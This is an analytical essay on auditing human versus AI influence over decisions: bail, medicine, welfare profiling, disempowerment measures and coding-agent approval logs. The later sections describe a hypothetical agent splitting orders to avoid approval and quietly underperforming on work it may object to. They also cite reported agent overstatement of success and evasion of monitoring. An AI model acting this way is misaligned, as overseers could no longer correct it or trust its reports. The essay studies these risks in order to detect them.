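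In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires* (2026), a blog exchange with Enns, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked whether Gilens's conclusions were so wrong, since proposals that the affluent like more than other people do are still more likely to become law. Enns answered that if this is an advantage, it works through a completely different mechanism. His article gives the example of a 1986 proposal to cut $700 million from Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. The cut had the support of 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor, so it belonged to the group of proposals with the better chance of adoption. But most affluent people opposed it, so that better chance was hardly an advantage to them.

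Enns suggests that billionaires or the largest corporations may instead be working against the interests of nearly everyone else. To test this, researchers would need to record what those people and companies wanted before each decision, and find enough cases in which the merely affluent wanted something different.

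## Officials and algorithmic recommendations: who prevails when they disagree

Gilens and Enns had to infer who had influence from opinion polls and government policy, without seeing how anyone in government reached a decision. An office that uses an AI system is easier to study, because its officials decide many similar cases and a researcher can ask what they think before they see the recommendation. Officials and the system usually agree, so when a decision matches the recommendation, the official might have made the same decision without it.

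### Auditing an office step by step

A decisional audit of such an office has four steps:

1. The official studies the case and records a judgement.
2. The AI system produces a recommendation without access to that judgement, and the office stores it.
3. The official sees the recommendation and makes the final decision.
4. The researcher later records the outcome, such as whether a patient had the disease or a defendant came back to court.

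The cases in which the official's recorded judgement differs from the AI's recommendation form the disagreement set. They meet Dahl's requirement that preferences conflict, and a researcher who includes every case does not have to choose key decisions as Dahl did. The audit's main result is:

AI's share of victories = (final decisions in the disagreement set that match the AI) ÷ (all cases in the disagreement set)

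Suppose Alderford's housing office must either approve or refuse each of 1,000 applications for emergency rent grants. The officials' first judgements match the AI's recommendations in 850 cases and differ in 150. In 120 of those 150, the official switches to the AI's recommendation, so the recommendation prevails in 80 per cent of disagreements. In the other 30, the official overrides the AI, meaning that the final decision departs from the recommendation. If officials never override a recommendation they initially agreed with, overrides make up 3 per cent of all cases.

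Without the recorded judgements, the researcher would see only the 3 per cent. Three quite different offices could produce that figure:

| Cases in which the official first disagreed | Overrides | Overrides as a share of 1,000 cases | AI's share of victories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 3% | 0% |
| 150 | 30 | 3% | 80% |
| 600 | 30 | 3% | 95% |

The officials always kept to their own view in the top row, where the AI changed nothing, but abandoned it 570 times in the bottom row. A low override rate therefore doesn't show whether officials agreed with the AI or deferred to it.

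The 80 per cent figure may overstate the AI's effect, because some officials would have changed their minds on a second look. The office could test this by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of cases and asking officials to reconsider anyway. If they moved to the hidden recommendation in 10 per cent of disagreements, showing it would raise the probability that they adopt it from 0.1 to 0.8, so the AI's power in these cases would be 0.7 by Dahl's measure. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with this kind of control group. Its 1,500 participants worked on problems such as dividing money or forecasting share prices, and some made their final decisions without talking to an AI.

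The AI's recommendation also has to be independent of the official's judgement. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a trial with 70 American doctors. One group wrote down their diagnoses and then pasted them, with the case, into a customised version of GPT-4 that was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers. Even so, its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48 per cent of a sample of these cases, compared with 3 per cent when it had not seen them. An audit that showed the AI the official's judgement before it made a recommendation would miss many disagreements.

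Some decisions are numbers, so the result can fall between the official's judgement and the algorithm's recommendation. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a game in which participants act as city managers and make one forecast before receiving advice and another afterwards. If a manager first forecasts 100, the AI recommends 200 and the manager settles on 160, the forecast has moved 60 per cent of the way towards the AI's recommendation. The game also includes advice from a human expert, so researchers can check whether people defer to AI in particular or to any adviser.

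### Doctors advised by language models

Some of the best recent measurements come from medicine. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 questions each. They answered each question, saw a language model's answer and its sources, and could then revise their own answer.

In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the physician adopted the correct answer in 110 of them. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the physician kept the correct answer in 31. The AI's answer therefore prevailed in at most 127 of these 219 disagreements, or 58 per cent. The share across all disagreements could be somewhat different, because both were wrong in another 44 cases and may have given different answers in some of them.

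These physicians gave up their own answer in 64 per cent of the cases where it was wrong and 35 per cent of those where it was right, so they were not simply obeying the AI. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But the AI's own accuracy, calculated from the same counts, was 87.5 per cent, so the physicians would have done better on average by always accepting its answer.

When the AI was wrong and the physician was right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. This does not prove that the sources persuaded them, because physicians already inclined to accept the AI's answer may have read its sources more generously. Randomly showing or hiding the sources would help settle this.

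Asking people for their own judgement first may also affect what they do later. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent and those who wrote down their own first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers suggest that the AI's advice is more persuasive before a doctor has reached a view. If so, an audit that requires officials to record their own judgement first will find less deference than occurs in their ordinary work.

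Researchers can avoid that problem by varying the advice instead of recording a prior judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to win the radiologists' trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The result shows how much a trusted recommendation can change an expert's judgement, but not how often a real system would mislead experts.

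Ordinary practice may be different. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some consultations followed a session with a chatbot. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the doctors' notes on these consultations from notes on consultations without the chatbot. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but comparing two groups of notes could miss occasional cases in which doctors changed their minds about individual patients.

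### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a much simpler system to divide unemployed people into three "profiles". A counsellor interviewed each person and chose from fixed answers on a questionnaire. The software then added up points and recommended a profile. About a third of the unemployed fell into the third profile, which excluded them from nearly all the regular programmes and which they could not appeal.

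The counsellor had the final say but seldom changed the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite official figures showing that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases, although 49.3 per cent of counsellors had done so at least once. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, put the correction rate below 4 per cent.

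Counsellors had reasons to accept a result they disagreed with. They had to type a justification for any change, and the software warned them that it registered every one, but they could accept the recommendation without explanation. In 2014 there were an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and that December the average interview took 5.2 minutes. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, similarly finds that policy, organisation, professional practice and technology all affect how well staff can oversee an algorithm.

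But the counsellors supplied much of the software's data, so the low rate does not show that it controlled them. The questionnaire had no option for homelessness as an obstacle to work, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" or a lack of job-seeking skills instead. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also describe counsellors making sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. In such a case the counsellor's judgement has prevailed, even though the record may show agreement with the AI.

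Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that many clerks treated the computer's result as final. Others treated it as one part of a broader diagnosis, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. An audit would have needed to record the counsellor's own choice of profile before anyone filled in the questionnaire. A second person could then have entered the answers from the same interview, to see how much the result depended on who entered them.

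### Judges and risk scores

American judges have departed from recommendations much more often. In the early 2000s Virginia's courts began using a risk score to identify nonviolent offenders who could safely avoid jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

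The recommendation still had an effect. Offenders whose scores fell just on the lenient side of the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just on the other side, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. People just either side of a cut-off are nearly alike, so these differences estimate the recommendation's effect, even though nobody recorded what the judges thought before seeing it.

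*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges overrode about 12 per cent of recommendations to release and over 50 per cent of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall. Because judges saw the recommendation alongside the other case facts, these rates do not show how often they initially disagreed with it. At the score where the recommendation changes from release to detention, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points, so the recommendation seems to have changed about one decision in seven near that score.

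A recommendation can change a judge's decision without giving the judge new information. In Kentucky, bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, an account of the research, that judges' decisions changed even when the predictions of risk did not. Albright thinks recommendations may change what a judge stands to lose from a decision.

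Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences if they release someone who commits another crime than if they lock up someone who would have been harmless. A low risk score gives them some protection. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The algorithm probably prevailed in a larger share of disagreements before those elections, but more likely because judges were concerned about voters than because they trusted it more.

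### When the count misleads

The audit assumes the recorded judgement is the official's own. Officials who have used a system for years may learn to predict it and, if disagreeing brings extra work, may record what they expect it to recommend. The audit would then find fewer disagreements as the AI's influence grew. Mayor Lee's critics raised the same problem when they suggested he proposed only what business leaders would accept. A researcher could look for this by comparing judgements made before and after the system was introduced, or by checking whether officials' first judgements shift in the same direction whenever the office changes the system's cut-off.

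*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes an AI adviser that estimates how likely a person is to accept a recommendation that contradicts their first decision, and may withhold it. An adviser that showed only advice people were likely to accept would prevail in nearly every recorded disagreement. The audit should therefore include recommendations that the system generated but did not display.

Time pressure and penalties also make officials give way without being persuaded. In a random half of cases, the office could require a written reason for accepting the AI's advice as well as for rejecting it. If the AI prevailed in 60 per cent of disagreements in those cases, down from 80 per cent, the extra paperwork for rejecting its advice would explain part of its success. The office could test the effect of workload similarly, by giving some officials fewer cases.

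A single percentage can also hide who gains and loses. Suppose the 150 disagreements in Alderford's housing office divide like this:

| AI's recommendation | Official's first judgement | Disagreements | AI prevails | AI's share of victories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Approve | 110 | 105 | 95% |
| Approve | Refuse | 40 | 15 | 38% |

Officials nearly always give in when the AI recommends refusal, and usually resist when it recommends payment. The most likely explanation may be that managers blame officials for money paid out wrongly but never hear about the families they refuse. If so, the same fear of blame would look like deference to the AI when it recommends refusal and like independence when it recommends payment. A researcher should also report the largest cases separately, since prevailing in 120 disagreements over small grants may matter less than a single decision that leaves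 a family homeless.

### The people who set the threshold

Officials can disagree with a recommendation while accepting the prediction behind it. Suppose an AI ranks ten grant applicants by their risk of misusing the money, and the office's rule is to fund the seven with the lowest risk. An official who accepts the ranking but would fund only five rejects the recommendation for two applicants, but the disagreement is with whoever set the cutoff at seven.

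Angelova and colleagues separated disagreements about the release threshold from disagreements about how to rank defendants by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 70 per cent of defendants, they compared the results with those the algorithm would achieve by releasing the 70 per cent with the lowest scores. Because the release rate is the same, the results will differ only if the judge ranks defendants differently.

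In Poland the threshold was a political decision. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained internal documents showing that the labour ministry had adjusted the scoring formula to put about 20 per cent of unemployed people in the first profile, 60 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third. It later changed the targets to 15, 70 and 15 per cent, and estimated that this would affect more than a tenth of the unemployed. Neither parliament nor the public knew about the targets. The law called for help suited to each person's needs, but the ministry had done no statistical analysis to make the profiles reflect those needs.

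When a Polish counsellor deferred to the computer, the ministry had often got its way. Its control was incomplete, since the actual shares Niklas gives, 2, 65 and 33 per cent, were far from either target. Still, an audit of the job centre alone would have counted these cases as wins for the AI, when they were partly wins for the officials who designed it. The audit should therefore also record who chose the system, who can change its formula and threshold, and whether frontline staff have ever got either changed.

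### Accuracy and authority

An AI's recommendations may prevail in most disagreements because they are right more often than the officials are. If the AI is right in 110 of Alderford's 150 disagreements and the official is right in 40, officials ought to change their minds frequently. The next table compares two offices where the AI's recommendation prevails in 80 per cent of disagreements.

| Result in the 150 disagreements | Office A | Office B |
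|---|---|---|
| AI prevailed and was right | 100 | 85 |
| AI prevailed and was wrong | 20 | 35 |
| Official prevailed and was right | 20 | 5 |
| Official prevailed and was wrong | 10 | 25 |
| Total right decisions | 120 | 90 |

Always following the AI would produce 110 right decisions. Officials in office A improve on that because 20 of their 30 overrides are right. Officials in office B would do better to stop overriding the AI, since only five of their 30 overrides are right, and overriding 30 recommendations at random would produce about eight right decisions. Officials win the same share of disagreements in both offices, so that share cannot show which office has the better arrangement.

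Most of the bail judges resembled office B. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that nearly 70 per cent did no better than random. The other 10 per cent outperformed it. In a survey, the more successful judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, and less on demographic factors such as race.

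The researchers had to make these estimates indirectly, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date. The court assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so the researchers could use lenient judges' records to estimate what similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have done if released. An audit of the housing office would face the same problem with families the office refused. The auditors might have to follow up those families or have the office approve a small random sample of those it would otherwise refuse.

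In medicine, too, human involvement does not guarantee an improvement. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises trials in which doctors working with a language model did not automatically outperform the model alone. If the model is more accurate, the human will be wrong in a larger share of disagreements, so it will be less worrying if the AI's recommendation often prevails.

However, an algorithm's accuracy is measured against a particular aim, and the official may have others. Virginia's risk score predicted reoffending, which is more common among the young. Judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency because they regard young people as less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac found that the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, but would have raised it by 15 if judges had fully complied. They found no robust evidence that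 the scores reduced reoffending, and they attribute this partly to the judges' leniency towards the young. Many of the judges' overrides were errors if judged only as predictions. A better algorithm could predict more precisely how likely a nineteen-year-old is to reoffend, but judges would still have to decide how much weight to give the defendant's youth.

Being right does not give an adviser the authority to decide. Alderford's council may follow its engineer's advice on bridges for twenty years and still be in charge, as long as it can ask for reasons, refuse without punishment and appoint someone else. An official who overrides the AI in a fifth of cases may have less authority than the council if managers reverse the overrides that matter. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation on European data protection law, quotes official guidelines that oversight must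 be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and notes that nobody has fully defined what makes it meaningful. An override rate cannot define this, because a good official should seldom override a good system. A more direct test would be to insert some plainly wrong recommendations, with a safeguard against harm, and see whether officials reject them and whether their managers let the rejections stand.

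## AI assistants and agents: what each method can and cannot show

A housing office decides the same kind of case many times a week, so an auditor can count how often each party prevails. It is much harder to find out whether people are losing influence to AI across an economy or a political system. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without a sudden takeover. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because these systems depend on human work and thought, and that AI could remove this dependence. They propose several measures to detect such a change.

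### Proposed measures of human influence

| Proposed measure | Closest method | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share and AI's share of GDP | Positional | Who decides how to spend the income |
| Unsupervised spending by AI systems | Positional | Spending that a person approves without checking |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Decisional | Whether the directors had wanted something else |
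| Share of widely consumed content that AI created | Positional | Whether the content changes what people think |
| Number and depth of people's relationships with AI | Partly reputational | Advice that people follow without any attachment |
| AI's role in courts, policy-making and security | Positional | How often officials ignore it |
| Complexity of legislation | None (an indirect sign that people cannot follow the law) | Other reasons for complicated laws |
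| Effect of democratic mechanisms on outcomes | Decisional | What voters would have got anyway |

Most of these measures record resources or roles, so they have the same weakness as a list of bank directors. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed around 60 per cent for more than a century, and a steep fall would matter a great deal to workers. But if AI's share rose to 30 per cent, the income could still belong to a few human shareholders, so most people would have lost influence, though not necessarily to AI.

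The number of corporate decisions made mainly by AI depends on what "mainly" means. Suppose an AI system makes a recommendation on each of the County Bank's 100 largest loans in Alderford, and the directors sign every decision. They follow the recommendation in 95 cases, having already agreed with it in 80 and changed their minds in 15. A researcher who counts signatures would find that AI made none of the decisions. Counting matches gives 95 per cent, and counting only changed minds gives 15 per cent. The measure used for officials in the previous section gives 75 per cent, because the directors ended up following the AI in 15 of the 20 cases where they had first disagreed with it.

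Deciding which decisions count as "major" raises the same problem as choosing key decisions. A company might leave acquisitions to its board while an AI system sets thousands of prices that together matter more than the acquisitions.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment extrapolate current trends and treat society as passive. They include feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but omit feedback that slows it, such as organised resistance. He also expects countries to diverge because their institutions differ. If he is right, a worldwide average of people's influence could stay level while they lost influence in one country and regained it in another.

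Jedlička also points out that a description can change what it describes. Suppose a government announced that AI made 40 per cent of major corporate decisions. Unions might demand limits, while companies might have a manager sign each decision to bring the figure down. If the figure later fell, people might have regained influence, or companies might only have changed their paperwork.

Open conflict would help a decisional researcher. Jedlička mentions the American screenwriters' union, which demanded rules on AI in 2023, and a researcher could compare such demands with the contract the union obtained. But resistance can fail, and Jedlička himself says the direct effects of the Luddites' machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues could therefore be right about who eventually loses even if they underestimated conflict.

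### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for loss of influence in individual conversations with the AI assistant Claude. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead this person about the forest's condition, press them to put economic needs first, or draft a public comment that does not express their view.

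A transcript seldom reveals what a person's values are, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. It rates each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

- reality distortion potential, where the assistant could distort the user's beliefs;
- value judgement distortion potential, where the user delegates moral judgements to it;
- action distortion potential, where the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values.

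On the third scale, asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild, and handing over many decisions in different areas of life counts as severe.

The sample came from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. In a test set, more than 95 per cent of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

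Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of all conversations, and signs of an action that conflicted with the user's values appeared in 0.018 per cent. The researchers detected no cases of actual value judgement distortion.

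Small errors could change such low rates considerably. In 1.5 million conversations, 0.076 per cent is 1,140. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 3,000 as "severe", about 500 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. The rates could also be too low, because the filter discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations in testing, and people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a broad picture, not precise estimates, and warn that other assistants may have different rates.

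### Reliance without a contest

The study mostly observes reliance. Users who wanted a moral verdict nearly always asked for it outright and rarely pushed back against the answer. They resisted advice about actions a little more often. But someone who asks "what should I do?" has not stated a preference that the assistant could override, so these conversations do not meet Dahl's requirement that preferences conflict. The transcripts also cannot show what the user would have done without the advice.

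The clearest hints of disagreement come from users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. Some wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. They may well have held a different view beforehand, but they said so after the message had caused trouble. Users whose messages were well received had less reason to try to recall any doubts.

The study also found a kind of influence that a count of disagreements would miss. The most common source of reality distortion potential was Claude validating what the user already believed, including elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution. Such a conversation would be counted as one where the user prevailed, because the assistant endorsed the user's opinion, but the user may leave it more firmly convinced of something false. To measure this, researchers would have to ask volunteers before and after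 the conversation how confident they are in the belief.

Users' satisfaction is also a poor guide, because people can object to influence only if they notice it. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but those in which users regretted their actions received lower ratings.

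Some of the evidence is reputational. The researchers recorded "authority projection", in which users treat the assistant as a superior, for example by writing "you know better than me". Signs of actual disempowerment were more common in these conversations. Unprompted remarks may reveal more than answers to a questionnaire, but they still need careful reading, because the rating model also flagged users who had cast themselves as the master and Claude as the servant, the opposite relationship.

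### Who may act, and who is said to decide

An AI agent is a system with tools for actions such as running code, sending messages or placing orders. Suppose Alderford's council uses one to buy supplies. A positional researcher would read its permissions and find that it can spend up to $5,000 on an order without approval. A reputational researcher would ask staff to say who decides on purchases, and most might name the finance director because she signs the large orders. A decisional researcher would follow each order from proposal to payment and record what the director refused, changed or later reversed.

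Last year the agent placed 180 orders within its limit, worth $300,000 in total, and proposed 20 larger ones worth $700,000. It had sole authority over 90 per cent of the orders but only 30 per cent of the money. If it began splitting $8,000 orders into pairs of $4,000 orders, its permissions would stay the same, but the director would no longer decide on those purchases.

Permissions are still worth recording because somebody chose them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately decide how autonomous an agent is, and that autonomy need not increase automatically with capability. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes a way to score an agent without running it, by inspecting the code that operates it for the agent's possible impact and the oversight it is under. An inspector could use this method to learn that an agent is able to pay a supplier without asking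 anyone, but not to learn how often it will do so.

Being present in the process is also a kind of position. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. The estimates cover customers who build their own agents on Claude, and Anthropic cannot see any checks those customers carry out later. A person can also be involved without reading the request closely.

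For reputational evidence, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews. It also examined how its staff used Claude Code, its programming agent, so a researcher can check opinions against logs. But these employees work for the company that sells the agent, and people who approve fifty requests a day may sincerely feel in charge whether or not they are. It would be better to ask whose objection would stop a particular change, as Guseman and Hall suggested for highways.

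### Approvals, interruptions and corrections

Programmers' logs provide the best public evidence of what people do when an agent proposes something. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission to act, but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with various coding agents from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. These users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns, and in another 45.7 per cent they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure.

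A researcher who looked only at permissions would conclude that users nearly always defer, while one who read users' messages would conclude that they object about half the time. The two figures come from different users, but they probably differ mainly because they measure different things. A permission request concerns a single step, often a trivial one, while a correction usually responds to a finished piece of work.

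An average rejection rate can hide disagreement over the decisions that matter. In a task with one plan and fifty permission requests, users will reject on average 0.39 plans and 1.5 requests. The overall rejection rate is then only 3.7 per cent, even though users reject 39 per cent of plans.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to see how carefully people review requests, and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command that would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. This resembles the earlier proposal to test officials with deliberately wrong recommendations. The testers had no work of their own at risk, so users with real projects may take more care. Anthropic was also arguing for an alternative to manual approval. Even so, a 97 per cent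 approval rate is weak evidence that users agree with the agent.

In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing a person's approval of each action with an automated check as the default for many users. An audit must now record who or what approved each action, because "approved" in a log may mean that one AI system accepted another's proposal.

People who stop approving every step can still intervene. Anthropic found in its earlier study that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible but depends on how much the agent does in a turn. If a turn averaged five actions for new users and twenty for experienced ones,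 experienced users would interrupt 0.45 times per 100 actions, compared with once for new users.

Many interruptions are not disagreements. Users stopped Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7 per cent. An auditor who counted every interruption as a case of the user prevailing over Claude would overstate both the amount of conflict and the users' success.

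The sessions Baumann and colleagues collected come closer to showing who won, because they link the conversation to the code the developer finally saved. Users kept 59.4 per cent of the code agents wrote. Where agents had written nearly all the saved code, users kept 65 per cent of the agents' code, which could mean that the code was better or that nobody looked at it closely. People also delete code because their plans have changed. A better measure would check whether the final version follows each correction. It would still cover only objections that users thought of after seeing the agent's work, and these developers are early adopters who may be unusually demanding.

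### Disagreement that leaves no refusal

All these counts depend on somebody objecting openly, but an agent could do worse work without saying so. Suppose Alderford's council has its purchasing agent search two similar sets of invoices for overcharging. The council tells the agent that it will use the first set to claim refunds and the second to drop small local suppliers. The agent finds 75 per cent of the overcharges in the first set but only 60 per cent in the second, and reports both jobs as complete.

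The agent's success rate on the second job was a fifth lower than on the first set, but a log of the job would show only a request, an apparently willing response and a list of overcharges. The decisional method's usual rules would count this as the council prevailing, because the agent did what it was told.

If an AI assistant does poorly on one test, the result doesn't show whether it was unwilling or unable to do better. An auditor could plant the same kinds of overcharge in two sets of records and vary only the stated purpose, which is close to Dahl's comparison of two probabilities. If the assistant finds 60 per cent of the overcharges in one set and 75 per cent in the other, the auditor would need about 150 planted overcharges in each set to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and few councils could do this for every kind of work.

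Even a clear gap would leave its cause uncertain. The agent might object to dropping the suppliers, or the wording might only have led it to search less thoroughly, so "disagreement" may not be the right word. Either way, the consequence for the council is much the same. It could respond to an open refusal by arguing, changing the task or giving it to someone else, but not to a refusal it does not know about. Auditors should therefore be careful about treating a low refusal rate as a sign of human control.

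People can also avoid a contest without noticing. A team may stop proposing work that its agent does badly, much as Atlanta's mayors favoured projects that business leaders would support. The log would then contain no refusal or poor result.

### Records that the agent cannot edit

An agent's own account of what it did may be false. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis that found that agents overstated their success in 1.8 per cent of the published sessions and that severe evasion of monitoring occurred in 1.9 per cent. These rates are low, but an auditor who relies on the agent's reports cannot tell which sessions are affected.

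Researchers who relied on Mayor Lee's account of urban renewal faced a similar problem, and archives helped correct it. For an agent, the equivalent of an archive is a record it cannot alter, such as a bank statement, a supplier's invoice or a protected history of changes to files. If Alderford's purchasing agent reports 200 orders and the bank statement shows 207 payments, the auditor has seven payments to investigate.

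Permissions also show which records the agent could have changed. If it could edit or switch off its own activity log, an empty log does not prove that nothing happened. The auditor should find out who could edit or switch off each source before using it to decide who prevailed.

Independence also matters when classifying records. Both Sharma and colleagues and Anthropic used Claude models to interpret what Claude and its users had done. Privacy is a good reason not to have people read millions of conversations, but a model might miss the same things when it rates a conversation as when it takes part in one. Auditors could have people read a random sample of conversations from users who consent, including conversations the model rated as harmless, and run another company's model on the same sample.
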